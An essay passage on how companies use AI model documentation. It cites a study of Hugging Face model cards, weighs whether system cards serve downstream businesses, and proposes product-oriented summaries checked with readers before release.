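There is little direct evidence on how companies use model documentation. In the largest study of what it contains, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The sections they most often left empty included limitations and evaluation, which a downstream provider needs most.

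The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. This suggests that documentation helps people choose a model, but it doesn't show that they read the limitations or changed their products in response. Researchers would have to study the products to find that out, for example by checking whether companies had tested the uses that a card listed as untested.

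People often complain that developers write system cards for regulators and experts, and for a company like the bank, the complaint is largely fair. A card can have long chapters on biological weapons and cyberattacks without covering how well the model handles Estonian.

However, a simpler card could easily leave out the conditions that make a result usable, such as the token limit used for Tern's coding score. Experts also need the detail to check the developer's claims, and when they find a mistake, other customers benefit.

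A developer could keep the full card and add a summary of a few pages for companies that build on the model, organized by type of product. Each finding would appear with its conditions and a reference to the relevant part of the card. Someone would have to update both documents with every release, since an outdated summary could do more harm than none. Before publishing the summary, the auditors could ask staff at a few downstream companies to read it and say which of ten planned uses the audit covered. If several of them thought the audit covered Estonian when it didn't, the auditors would need to rewrite the summary.
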